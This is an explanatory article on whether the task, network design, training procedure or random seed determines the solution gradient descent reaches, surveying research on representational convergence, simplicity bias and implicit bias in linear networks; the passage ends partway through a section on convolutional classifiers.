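# Network design versus training procedure: what decides which solution gradient descent finds

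## What counts as a design, a training procedure and a solution

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights using examples. Two trained networks can score equally well on the same examples and still compute their answers differently. Machine-learning researchers disagree about what causes these differences. The possible causes are the task, the network's design, the training procedure and chance.

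In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting weights. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers then matched each unit (a single element that responds to some pattern in the image) in one network with its closest counterpart in another. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated almost perfectly and the worst at about 0.3. The networks had nearly the same accuracy, but only some of the features they had learned were the same. Whether they count as one solution or four depends on whether a solution is defined by its accuracy or by its learned features.

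### Networks, weights and gradient descent

Most networks consist of layers of units. A unit multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero (the ReLU). The loss is a single number for how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers on the training examples. Gradient descent starts from random weights, works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes the step as

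θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for its slopes and η for the step size, or learning rate. Training repeats the step many times. The rule that turns slopes into steps is the optimizer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples, and optimizers such as Adam and Shampoo also rescale the steps.

A network's design, or architecture, is the part of its structure that training does not change: its layers, their connections, and which weights are absent or shared. In a fully connected design, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, each through its own weight. A convolutional design applies the same set of weights at every position of an image or signal, so it can detect the same pattern anywhere. A recurrent design processes a sequence one element at a time, using the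 same weights at each step to update a fixed-size memory. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each position in a text draws information from other positions through attention, a mechanism that computes from the text itself how much to draw from each.

The training procedure is everything the experimenter chooses other than the design and the data, such as the optimizer, the learning rate, any penalty on large weights, the method of drawing the starting weights and the length of training. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices within one run, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. The seed therefore determines the exact starting weights, but their average size is part of the procedure.

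### Why the data do not settle the weights

For example, a network might have only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). Its one training example is the input (1, 2) with the right answer 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits this example perfectly, and those pairs form a line. Gradient descent on the squared error ends at (1, 2) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (3, 1) if it starts from (2, −1). Both times it reaches the point on the line nearest to its start. Vardi explains that gradient descent in very small steps does this for any linear predictor with this loss. Coordinate descent, an optimizer that moves only the weight with the steepest slope, ends at (0, 2.5) if it starts from (0, 0). All three solutions have a loss of zero, but for the new input (1, 0) they output 1, 3 and 0.

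The same is true of large networks, but with many more dimensions. Each data point puts one equation on the weights, and when there are many more weights than equations, most directions remain free. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) proves that when a network has n weights and fewer data points, d, the perfect fits usually form a set of n − d dimensions. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 data points, that set would have 950,000 dimensions. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) restates the theorem for networks with several outputs, where each data point counts once for every output, and adds that the set may be empty if the design cannot fit the data.

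These dimension counts overstate the variety of solutions. Li and colleagues point out that reordering the units within a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different list of weights that computes exactly the same function. With ReLU units, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the function unchanged. Much of the solution set is therefore one function written in many ways, and the rest consists of functions that agree on the training examples but differ elsewhere.

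So something other than the data has to select among the fits, and this is called inductive bias. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis, other than agreement with the training examples, for preferring one generalization to another. Implicit bias is the narrower term for a preference that comes from gradient descent itself, without any penalty in the loss, such as the pull towards the nearest point in the two-weight example.

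### Three kinds of restriction

A designer can restrict a network in ways that have quite different consequences for this selection.

Some design restrictions shrink the function class, the set of input-output functions that some choice of weights can express. No optimizer can find a function outside this class. A single layer of weights with a threshold at the end cannot compute "one or the other but not both", and a recurrent network whose memory has only a few distinguishable states cannot recall an arbitrarily long list.

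Other restrictions keep every function and change only the parameterization, which is the way weights map to functions. In the two-weight network, for example, we can write w₁ as u₁² − v₁² and w₂ as u₂² − v₂², and train the four new numbers. Any pair (w₁, w₂) is still available. If all four numbers start at 0.01, w₁ and w₂ begin at zero as before, but gradient descent in small steps now ends near (0.02, 2.49) instead of (1, 2). This happens because the slope with respect to each new number is proportional to that number, so the weight that grows faster at first pulls further and further ahead. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies the same effect in deep networks without nonlinear functions. The paper's fully connected and convolutional networks can both express every linear function of the input, but gradient descent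 takes them to different classifiers.

Sharing weights can reduce the set of functions a network can represent or leave it unchanged, depending on the rest of the network. Gunasekar and colleagues' convolutional networks lose no functions because their last layer is fully connected. If that layer is replaced with an average over all positions, weight sharing does remove functions, because the network then gives the same output for a pattern and a shifted copy of it (apart from effects at the edges).

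Another kind of restriction forces the network to compute in a form that a person can read. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote RASP programs by hand and turned them into network weights. A readable design does the reverse, restricting training to weights that can be translated back into a program. Such a design usually also removes functions or changes the parameterization. It needs separate treatment because the experimenter can read off how the trained network works, whereas finding this out for an ordinary network takes a long investigation that can go wrong.

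*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) separates "restriction biases", which rule hypotheses out, from soft biases, which keep every hypothesis but favour some. A penalty on large weights is a soft bias. A change of parameterization is hard to classify this way because it is part of the design, but its effect under gradient descent is a soft preference.

### Four levels at which solutions agree or differ

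For example, two algorithms can sort the same list in different ways. Insertion sort takes the items one by one and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list into halves, sorts each half the same way and then merges the two. Given 5, 2, 4, 1, insertion sort produces 2, 5, 4, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 1 and finally 1, 2, 4, 5. Merge sort makes the ordered pairs 2, 5 and 1, 4 and interleaves them to get 1, 2, 4, 5.

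The two give the same outputs on the training distribution, meaning the kind of inputs that training supplied. They also behave the same way on new kinds of input, since both sort any list. The second agreement does not follow from the first. A procedure that compares numbers as text, the way a dictionary orders words, matches both on every list of single digits but puts 10 before 9. If the training lists held only single digits, all three would get the same training score.

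Networks trained with identical settings can give the same outputs within the trained range and different outputs outside it. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021) trained recurrent networks to receive two pulses and emit a third, with the same interval between the second and third as between the first and second. The networks gave the same outputs for intervals in the trained range of 20 to 50 time steps. On longer intervals, one network emitted the third pulse before the second arrived, and another went into a repeating cycle of activity.

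The next level is representation, the pattern of internal activations by which a network encodes its inputs. Two copies of merge sort can go through identical steps while one stores its numbers in decimal and the other in binary. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so a single picture shows a network's entire behaviour. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from SGD. Both draw the same skull, but their internal activation patterns look nothing alike.

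To measure such differences, researchers feed both networks the same inputs and record each network's activations in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. They then have to decide which differences between the tables to ignore. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list six groups of transformations that various measures ignore, from reordering the units to arbitrary stretching and shifting. This choice alone can determine the result. For example, a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation treats all tables of full rank as equivalent when there are more units than inputs. Klabunde and colleagues also explain that if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. Networks with equal outputs may still have different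 representations.

The last level is the algorithm, the sequence of intermediate quantities by which a network gets from input to output. Insertion sort and merge sort differ at this level. What counts as the same algorithm is partly a matter of convention. *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) treats an algorithm as a set of programs, so Ann's and Bob's separate merge sort programs count as one algorithm. But *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that competent computer scientists will not always agree on which programs belong in the same set. For instance, they might disagree about whether quicksort is a single algorithm or a different one for each kind of item it sorts.

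Whether two networks use the same algorithm may be a matter of degree. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first and two count duplicates. From each program they generated 100 transformers, all at least 96% accurate, and computed a score that is 1 when two groups of networks cannot be told apart by their representations and 0 when they always can. The sorting programs scored 0.43 against one another on average, and 0.01 against the counting programs, so different ways of sorting were closer to each other than to counting. The networks were hand-built, so these scores don't show what training produces. How finely to distinguish algorithms is also at issue in the dispute over two networks for modular addition, nicknamed Clock and Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular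 Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes them as different circuits that carry out the same, more abstract algorithm.

### Four views and their predictions

The first view is that the task decides, because a demanding enough task leaves so few good solutions that capable networks end up alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defends this view for the representations of large models. The second view is that the design decides, by excluding some functions and making others easy to reach through its parameterization. The third view is that the training procedure decides, because different optimizers take different paths through the weights and reach different kinds of solution. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues for this view. The fourth view is that even a fixed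 task, design and procedure leave several solutions open, and chance decides which one a given run reaches. Turner and colleagues' recurrent networks are evidence for this view.

| View | Change only the design | Change only the optimizer | Change only the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task decides | Little difference, if both networks can do the task well | Little difference | Little difference |
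| The design decides | A different solution, even with the same function class | Much the same solution | The same solution |
| The training procedure decides | Less difference than a new optimizer makes | A different kind of solution | The same kind of solution |
| Several solutions stay open | Different odds, or a different set of possible solutions | Different odds, or a different set of possible solutions | Sometimes a different solution |

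Hardly anyone holds a pure form of the view in any of these rows. Gunasekar and colleagues prove theorems that are among the best support for the design view, but they note in the same paper that changing the optimizer also changes the bias. Pascanu and colleagues want the optimizer to be considered a third influence alongside design and data.

The predictions also need to specify the level at which networks are compared. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) notes that recurrent networks of different designs can look distinct in their representations but often share the same underlying dynamics. The same comparison can therefore favour the design view at the level of representations and the task view at the level of dynamics.

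Changing only one thing is harder than it looks in the table. Two designs rarely have the same number of weights, so they usually can't start from identical ones, and a learning rate that suits one design may stall the other's training. Optimizers are easier to compare because they can all start from identical weights, as SGD, AdamW (a version of Adam) and Shampoo did in one of Pascanu and colleagues' experiments. Even there, the researchers tuned the settings separately for each optimizer to keep differences in speed from distorting the result, so they were comparing each optimizer together with its tuned settings.

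## The view that the task decides the solution

The case for convergence starts from the idea that each training example and each task rules out some networks. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can rely on ear shape, fur or the usual background. If it must also name the breed, outline the animal and describe the scene, most of those shortcuts stop working. Huh and colleagues' multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. If few enough remain, a convolutional network and a transformer that both do well on the tasks should learn much the same representation.

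Huh and colleagues add two more causes, because the counting argument leaves gaps. A small network may be unable to express any of the best representations, so two small networks of different designs can learn different suboptimal ones. Under the capacity hypothesis, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution, and so to arrive at the same one. But a large network can also express needlessly complicated versions of a good solution. The simplicity bias hypothesis therefore adds that deep networks are biased towards simple fits, and that this bias is stronger in larger networks.

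Only the first cause is about the task. Network size is part of the design, and Huh and colleagues attribute the bias towards simple solutions partly to penalties used in training and partly to deep networks themselves. So even the strongest defence of the task view depends on design and training procedure pushing every network in the same direction.

### Matching units between separately trained networks

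Li and colleagues presented their 2015 comparison of four image classifiers as a first attempt to find out whether networks converge on the same features. They paired units in the same layer of different networks by how strongly their activations correlated on the ImageNet validation images. One method matched each unit with its most strongly correlated counterpart, even if another unit already had that match. The other matched units one-to-one to maximize the total correlation.

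The two pairings gave most units the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of units to represent the same thing. If one network represents human faces with six units and the other with five, the sixth unit has to pair with an almost unrelated one.

Matches were rarer in the deeper layers. In the first layer, 17% of the units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

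A unit without a counterpart in the other network might still be a mixture of features that network has. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit's activation from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. A good prediction needed an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers could not tell whether the features differed or the fitting had failed.

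The networks differed only in their random seed, so the task of classifying ImageNet did not determine what each unit learned, even for a single design. The task came closer to determining what small groups of units represented together in the first two layers. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), whose work Huh and colleagues review, found a similar pattern by "stitching" networks together. They used a single trained layer to join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another, then checked whether the result still worked. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

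### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose a much broader claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption are both partial records of the same event, so a good enough model of either photographs or captions should recover the structure of the events behind them.

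They derive this for an idealized world in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event. Their argument concerns contrastive learners, which learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. The best representation for this task gives each pair of observations a similarity that equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the value is log 4. An image learner and a text learner see the same events under different labels, so they arrive at the same table of similarities. The argument breaks down when one kind of data leaves something out. Huh and colleagues ask, for instance, how an image could convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech".

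For real models, the researchers compared lists of neighbours, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images closest to it in a vision model's representation, and the ten captions closest to its own caption in a language model's representation. The image's score is the fraction of items that the two lists share, so two shared items give a score of 0.2. They averaged the scores over all images for each pair of layers and took the highest average as the alignment of the two models.

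Language models that were better at predicting text aligned better with vision models. The highest alignment score was only 0.16, where identical representations would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. They also compared 78 vision models with each other and found that those that solved more of 19 test tasks had more similar representations.

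These comparisons are weaker evidence about design than they seem. The vision and language models in the first comparison were all transformers, so they differed mainly in their data. The 78 vision models included 17 transformers and 61 convolutional networks, but they also differed in their objectives and training data, with some trained on synthetic images. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers' preference for designs that suit the available hardware could also make models converge, whatever the task.

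### Disputes over the measure

The main alternative to neighbour lists is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak link between performance and similarity when they used CKA. They consider CKA too strict, since the exact similarity between unrelated inputs, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) treats this as a weakness of the hypothesis, because the link then depends on one measure.

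In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that a model's size can inflate its similarity scores. If two unrelated representations have d units each and are compared on n inputs, their CKA score grows roughly in proportion to d/n, because accidental correlations always appear when there are many units and few inputs. In the model pairs that Huh and colleagues used, this ratio went up to 8. The neighbour score of unrelated representations is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours, so it does not depend on width. Depth can inflate both scores, because deeper models have more pairs of layers and so more chances of a high best match by luck. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

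Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling one model's inputs so that captions no longer matched their images. They repeated the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers, for many shuffles and set the new zero at the score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded. If the raw score is 0.40 and this threshold is 0.30, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

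Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation with its neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Further tests showed that the models agreed on which inputs were close together but not on how close they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which inputs are near each other.

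Two later papers make finer distinctions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) orders the criteria for alignment by strength. One criterion links all the inputs into a tree with the smallest total distance and counts the links that two models share. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis? Structure over Geometry* (2026) treats "local or global" and "relations or distances" as separate questions and tests each combination. It finds that models agree more on relations than on distances.

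In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question the neighbour lists used to compare models. A collection of 1,024 images may contain nothing very similar to a photograph of a car, so the nearest neighbours in both models are whatever is least different. With millions of images, a vision model's nearest neighbours can be cars in the same pose, while a language model's can be captions that name the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but they argue that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so the score shows only partial, coarse agreement. When they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten items, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew.

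This affects the Aristotelian hypothesis too. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement that survived the correction is agreement about broad categories. They also found that the trend towards better alignment levels off in recent language models.

Koepke and colleagues' criticism applies to comparisons between image models and text models. Pairs of models that both worked with images, or both with text, continued to agree as the collection grew. This is good evidence for a more modest task view, limited to networks that work with the same kind of data. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025) likewise found that alignment depends on how much information two kinds of data share.

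There is also a philosophical objection to the claim that these representations are about reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation cannot solve the "disjunction problem". If a unit is active for horses and for cows on a dark night, correlation alone does not settle whether it represents horses and is sometimes wrong, or represents "horse or cow in the dark" and is always right. Two networks could share this unit without sharing an accurate model of animals.

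### Matching features between a state-space model and a transformer

Neighbour scores do not identify the features that two models share. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) looked for shared features in two small language models of very different designs, the transformer Pythia-70m and the state-space model Mamba-130m. State-space models are a type of recurrent network, and Mamba's fixed-size memory makes copying and recall harder.

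Single units in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so matching units directly would be of little use. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks a layer's activations down into more recognizable parts. Its encoder turns the activations h into a longer list z of feature strengths, and its decoder D rebuilds the activations from this list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard training loss as the average of

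‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding h. The second adds up the sizes of the feature strengths, so training keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets the weight of this term. Ideally, each feature then stands for one thing, such as dates or web addresses. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among the tool's known problems.

Nagaraj and colleagues ran Mamba and Pythia on 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia and recorded the tokens on which each middle-layer feature was active. They measured the overlap between two features as the number of tokens where both were active, divided by the number where at least one was. For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, they picked the Pythia feature with the greatest overlap. All but three of these best matches (99.98%) had an overlap above 0.35, which they classed as "aligned". They conclude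 that the statistics of language influence a model's features far more than its design does.

The figure of 99.98% is weaker evidence than it sounds. The best matches ranged from 0.234 to 0.411, and Nagaraj and colleagues chose their cut-off after seeing this range. At an overlap of 0.35, two equally common features share only about 52% of their tokens. The researchers also had no chance level for comparison, which they leave to future work. The chance level depends on how often the features are active. Two unrelated features that are each active on 1% of tokens would have an overlap of about 0.005, but if each were active on 52% of tokens, they would reach 0.35 by chance. Choosing the best of thousands of candidates raises the chance level further.

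Nagaraj and colleagues name the unequal dictionary sizes as their main limitation. Pythia's dictionary had 32,768 features, which gave each Mamba feature more candidates to match with and may have inflated the alignment rate. Mamba's smaller dictionary may also have forced unrelated things into one feature. That could explain the main difference they describe, in which one Mamba feature responded to timestamps in tables, slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12", while its closest Pythia counterpart responded only to the line breaks after timestamps. Another possible cause is Mamba's limited memory.

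Nagaraj and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2024), who compared Mamba and Pythia using correlations between feature strengths and also found broad agreement.

### A shared preference for simple features

Networks can also agree because they all make the same choice among many good solutions. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which any one of several features was enough to classify every example correctly. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. In one dataset with 50 features, the simplest needed a single cut. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts.

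To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values between examples, which broke its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the accuracy of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks to chance, while shuffling all the complex features at once left their classifications unchanged. On pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, four well-known image classifiers likewise relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

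Different designs did converge here, but the counting argument can't explain why, because the data allowed many perfect solutions. The networks converged because they were all biased toward the simplest one. Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. Starting from small random weights, gradient descent quickly increases the weights on the simple feature and hardly changes those on the complex one. This supports the simplicity bias hypothesis, but it also fits the view that the training procedure determines the solution. The bias persisted when the researchers changed the optimizer, which is evidence against that second view.

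However, the designs had little chance to differ on the synthetic data, because Shah and colleagues applied a random rotation that mixed the coordinates and left no local patterns for a convolutional network to use. All four classifiers in the picture experiment were convolutional.

The shared preference for simple features can make networks worse at the task. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the correct label for only 95% of examples, while each complex feature did so for all of them. Fully connected networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy. When trained without the simple feature, they learned to use the complex features and classified every example correctly.

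Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the feature a network prefers depends on the amount of training data. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, plus the number of bits it wastes per example multiplied by the number of examples. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while a more accurate solution takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The shortcut gives the shorter total below 2,250 examples, and the accurate solution gives the shorter total above that. They report that networks trained on coloured, watermarked digits switched features in the order the theory predicts.

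The networks that kept to the 95% feature fit this theory only if they had too few examples to make the switch worthwhile. Otherwise, gradient descent falls short of the theory's ideal learner. Marty and colleagues also note that the length of a solution's description depends on the learner. Design could therefore still matter under this theory, because a network whose design makes a feature easy to express could switch to it with less data than a network with another design would need.

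### From similar representations to the same algorithm

Two networks with similar representations may still compute their answers differently. Barez and colleagues distinguish between strong universality, where representations converge, and weak universality, where networks share algorithms but may encode them differently. They find more support for the weak form, because researchers keep finding the same attention patterns and circuits in different models. They describe the evidence for the strong form from similarity scores as fragile.

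Two networks can get a high similarity score even if they use different algorithms. Insertion sort and merge sort take different steps but end with the same sorted list. If two networks carried them out, their last layers could be identical, and a method that keeps only the best pair of layers would give them a perfect score. Networks can also look alike because they preserve the structure of their inputs, so two nearly identical photographs will probably stay close together in both. The score may also count information that later layers ignore. Better evidence comes from changing an intermediate quantity and checking whether the output changes as it would under the proposed algorithm.

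Researchers who examine a network's weights and circuits directly may still disagree about its algorithm. One such dispute concerns networks that learn to multiply the elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that can be done one after another and undone, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and has to name the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other.

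In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that such networks turn each element into a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and which sets a network used varied with the random seed. On this reading, the task determined a family of circuits from which each network learned some by chance.

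Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) explained such networks differently, using cosets, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. A coset is one of the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, the 120 rearrangements of five objects fall into five blocks of 24 according to where they send the fifth object. If the first rearrangement moves that object to place 2, and the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 4, the answer is in the block that sends the fifth object to place 4. A few facts of this kind identify the answer. A similar idea underlies the account of modular addition as an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

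Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, tried to reconcile the two explanations, which are likely to overlap mathematically. A rearrangement of five objects can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, where the position of the 1 in the fifth column shows where the fifth object goes. The same numbers can therefore be read as part of a matrix or as membership of a coset. Whether networks trained from different seeds have learned one algorithm or several depends on whether the whole family of solutions counts as a single algorithm.

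## The view that the network's design decides the solution

The case for design is clearest when two networks can express exactly the same functions, but gradient descent takes them to different functions on the same data. The difference then can't come from what each network is able to express. Researchers have worked out such cases exactly for linear networks, which have no ReLU or other nonlinear step and so compute a weighted sum of their inputs however many layers they have.

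### Squaring the weights of a two-weight network

In the earlier example of a network with two weights, the input is (1, 2), the right answer is 5, and gradient descent from zero ends at the weights (1, 2). The second input is twice the first, so the loss is always twice as steep for w₂ as for w₁, and w₂ moves twice as far at every step.

Suppose the network instead stores two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and uses their squares as weights, so w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂². This amounts to adding a layer. Each input now has a hidden unit of its own, with u as both its incoming and its outgoing weight. Write r for the output minus the right answer, so that the squared error is r². Its slope is 4ru₁ with respect to u₁ and 8ru₂ with respect to u₂. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the two numbers change at the rates

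du₁/dt = −4ru₁ and du₂/dt = −8ru₂

Each rate is proportional to the number itself, as with compound interest, and the interest rate for u₂ is always twice the rate for u₁. By the time u₁ has grown threefold, u₂ has grown ninefold. The same rule holds for their squares, so if w₁ and w₂ both start at e,

w₂/e = (w₁/e)², or w₂ = w₁²/e

Training ends when w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Substituting w₁²/e for w₂ gives a quadratic equation with one positive solution,

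w₁ = (e/4)(√(1 + 40/e) − 1)

For e = 1, the weights (w₁, w₂) end at about (1.35, 1.82). For e = 0.01, they end at about (0.16, 2.42), with w₁ having grown to 16 times its starting value and w₂ to 242 times. As e approaches zero, the solution approaches (0, 2.5), which gives the first input zero weight.

Squares can't be negative, so this network can't represent functions with negative weights. Its output also starts at 3e, which is far too high if e is large. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, avoid both problems by using the u² − v² weights introduced earlier, which can be negative and start at zero whenever u and v start equal. In their solution for this model, w₁ and w₂ are proportional to sinh(s) and sinh(2s), where s grows during training until the network fits the example. The table gives the end points for both versions.

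| Starting value of each square | End point with w = u² | End point with w = u² − v² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | (4.58, 0.21) | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 1 | (1.35, 1.82) | (0.92, 2.04) |
| 0.01 | (0.16, 2.42) | (0.16, 2.42) |
| 0.0001 | (0.02, 2.49) | (0.02, 2.49) |

In the top row, the simple squares start with an output of 300. Both weights have to shrink, and w₂ shrinks faster. The u² − v² version ends where plain weights would.

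### How the starting size changes the preference

A norm measures the size of a list of numbers. The l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squares. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. Among all the perfect fits in the example, (1, 2) has the smallest l2 norm, at 2.24, and (0, 2.5) has the smallest l1 norm, at 2.5. Minimizing the l1 norm tends to produce sparse solutions, which have many zeros.

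Woodworth and colleagues prove that the u² − v² model moves from one norm to the other as the starting size shrinks. If u and v all start at α and gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the fit with the smallest value of

Q = α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so Q ranks the fits as the l2 norm does when α² is large compared with the final weights. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log |z|, and the ranking approaches that of the l1 norm. The loss function does not include Q as a penalty.

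With plain weights, gradient descent finds the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. Woodworth and colleagues show that when it adjusts u and v instead, it ends close to the nearest perfect fit, as measured in u and v, but not exactly at it. The same happens in the two-weight example with simple squares. From u₁ = u₂ = 1, the nearest perfect fit has the weights (1.32, 1.84), whereas gradient flow ends at (1.35, 1.82).

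The solution comes close to the smallest l2 norm when α is only moderately large, but α may have to be exponentially small for it to come close to the smallest l1 norm. If the model uses third or higher powers instead of squares, which corresponds to a deeper network, a moderately small α is enough to come close to the smallest l1 norm.

Suppose only r of a network's d inputs affect the right answer. The number of training examples the network needs to generalize grows in proportion to r log d if its initial weights are small and in proportion to d if they are large, even though it fits the training data perfectly in both cases.

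In this model, the design creates the preference for sparse weights, and the initialization determines how strong that preference is. Plain weights started from zero never show it. The u² − v² weights show it fully only when they start from tiny values, and not at all when they start from 10 (the top row of the table). Starting size is part of the training procedure, so even in this example the design alone does not decide the solution.

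Width, which is part of the design, can have the same effect as the size of the starting weights. Woodworth and colleagues took a 10 × 10 table in which every row was a multiple of the same row, and trained a model to fill it in from 60 of its entries. The model was a product of two matrices with k hidden units between them, and its starting weights had a typical size of α. It recovered the 40 missing entries when α²k was well below 1, but left them at their random starting values when α²k was well above 1. Doubling k therefore moved the model towards the second outcome as much as doubling α² did.

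### Fully connected and convolutional classifiers

Gunasekar and colleagues prove theorems comparing linear versions of two network designs that people use in practice. Their networks sort inputs into two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1. Whatever its layers, each network computes a weighted sum β·x of the input x, where β is the list of overall weights that the layers produce together, and the sign of the sum gives the class. The training data are linearly separable, which means that at least one β, and usually infinitely many, will classify every example correctly.

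The margin of a classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. An input x lies at a distance of |β·x| / ‖β‖₂ from the boundary, where ‖β‖₂ is the l2 norm of β. Multiplying β by a positive constant does not move the boundary, so we can scale β until the smallest value of y(β·x) in the training set is 1. The margin is then 1/‖β‖₂. The classifier with the largest margin is therefore the β with the smallest l2 norm among those with y(β·x) ≥ 1 for every example. Minimizing another norm under the same constraint gives a different classifier.

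The convolutional result concerns Fourier coefficients. Any list of D numbers is a sum of waves that complete 0, 1, 2 and so on up to D − 1 cycles over the length of the list, and each Fourier coefficient gives the strength and the shift of one wave. The formula is

β̂[d] = (1/√D) Σ β[p] e^(−2πipd/D)

where p runs over the positions in the list. For a list of two numbers, the coefficients are (β₁ + β₂)/√2 and (β₁ − β₂)/√2. A list can be sparse in frequency without containing any zeros. A pure tone that completes 50 cycles in a recording of 1,000 samples fills almost all 1,000 positions but has only two nonzero Fourier coefficients.

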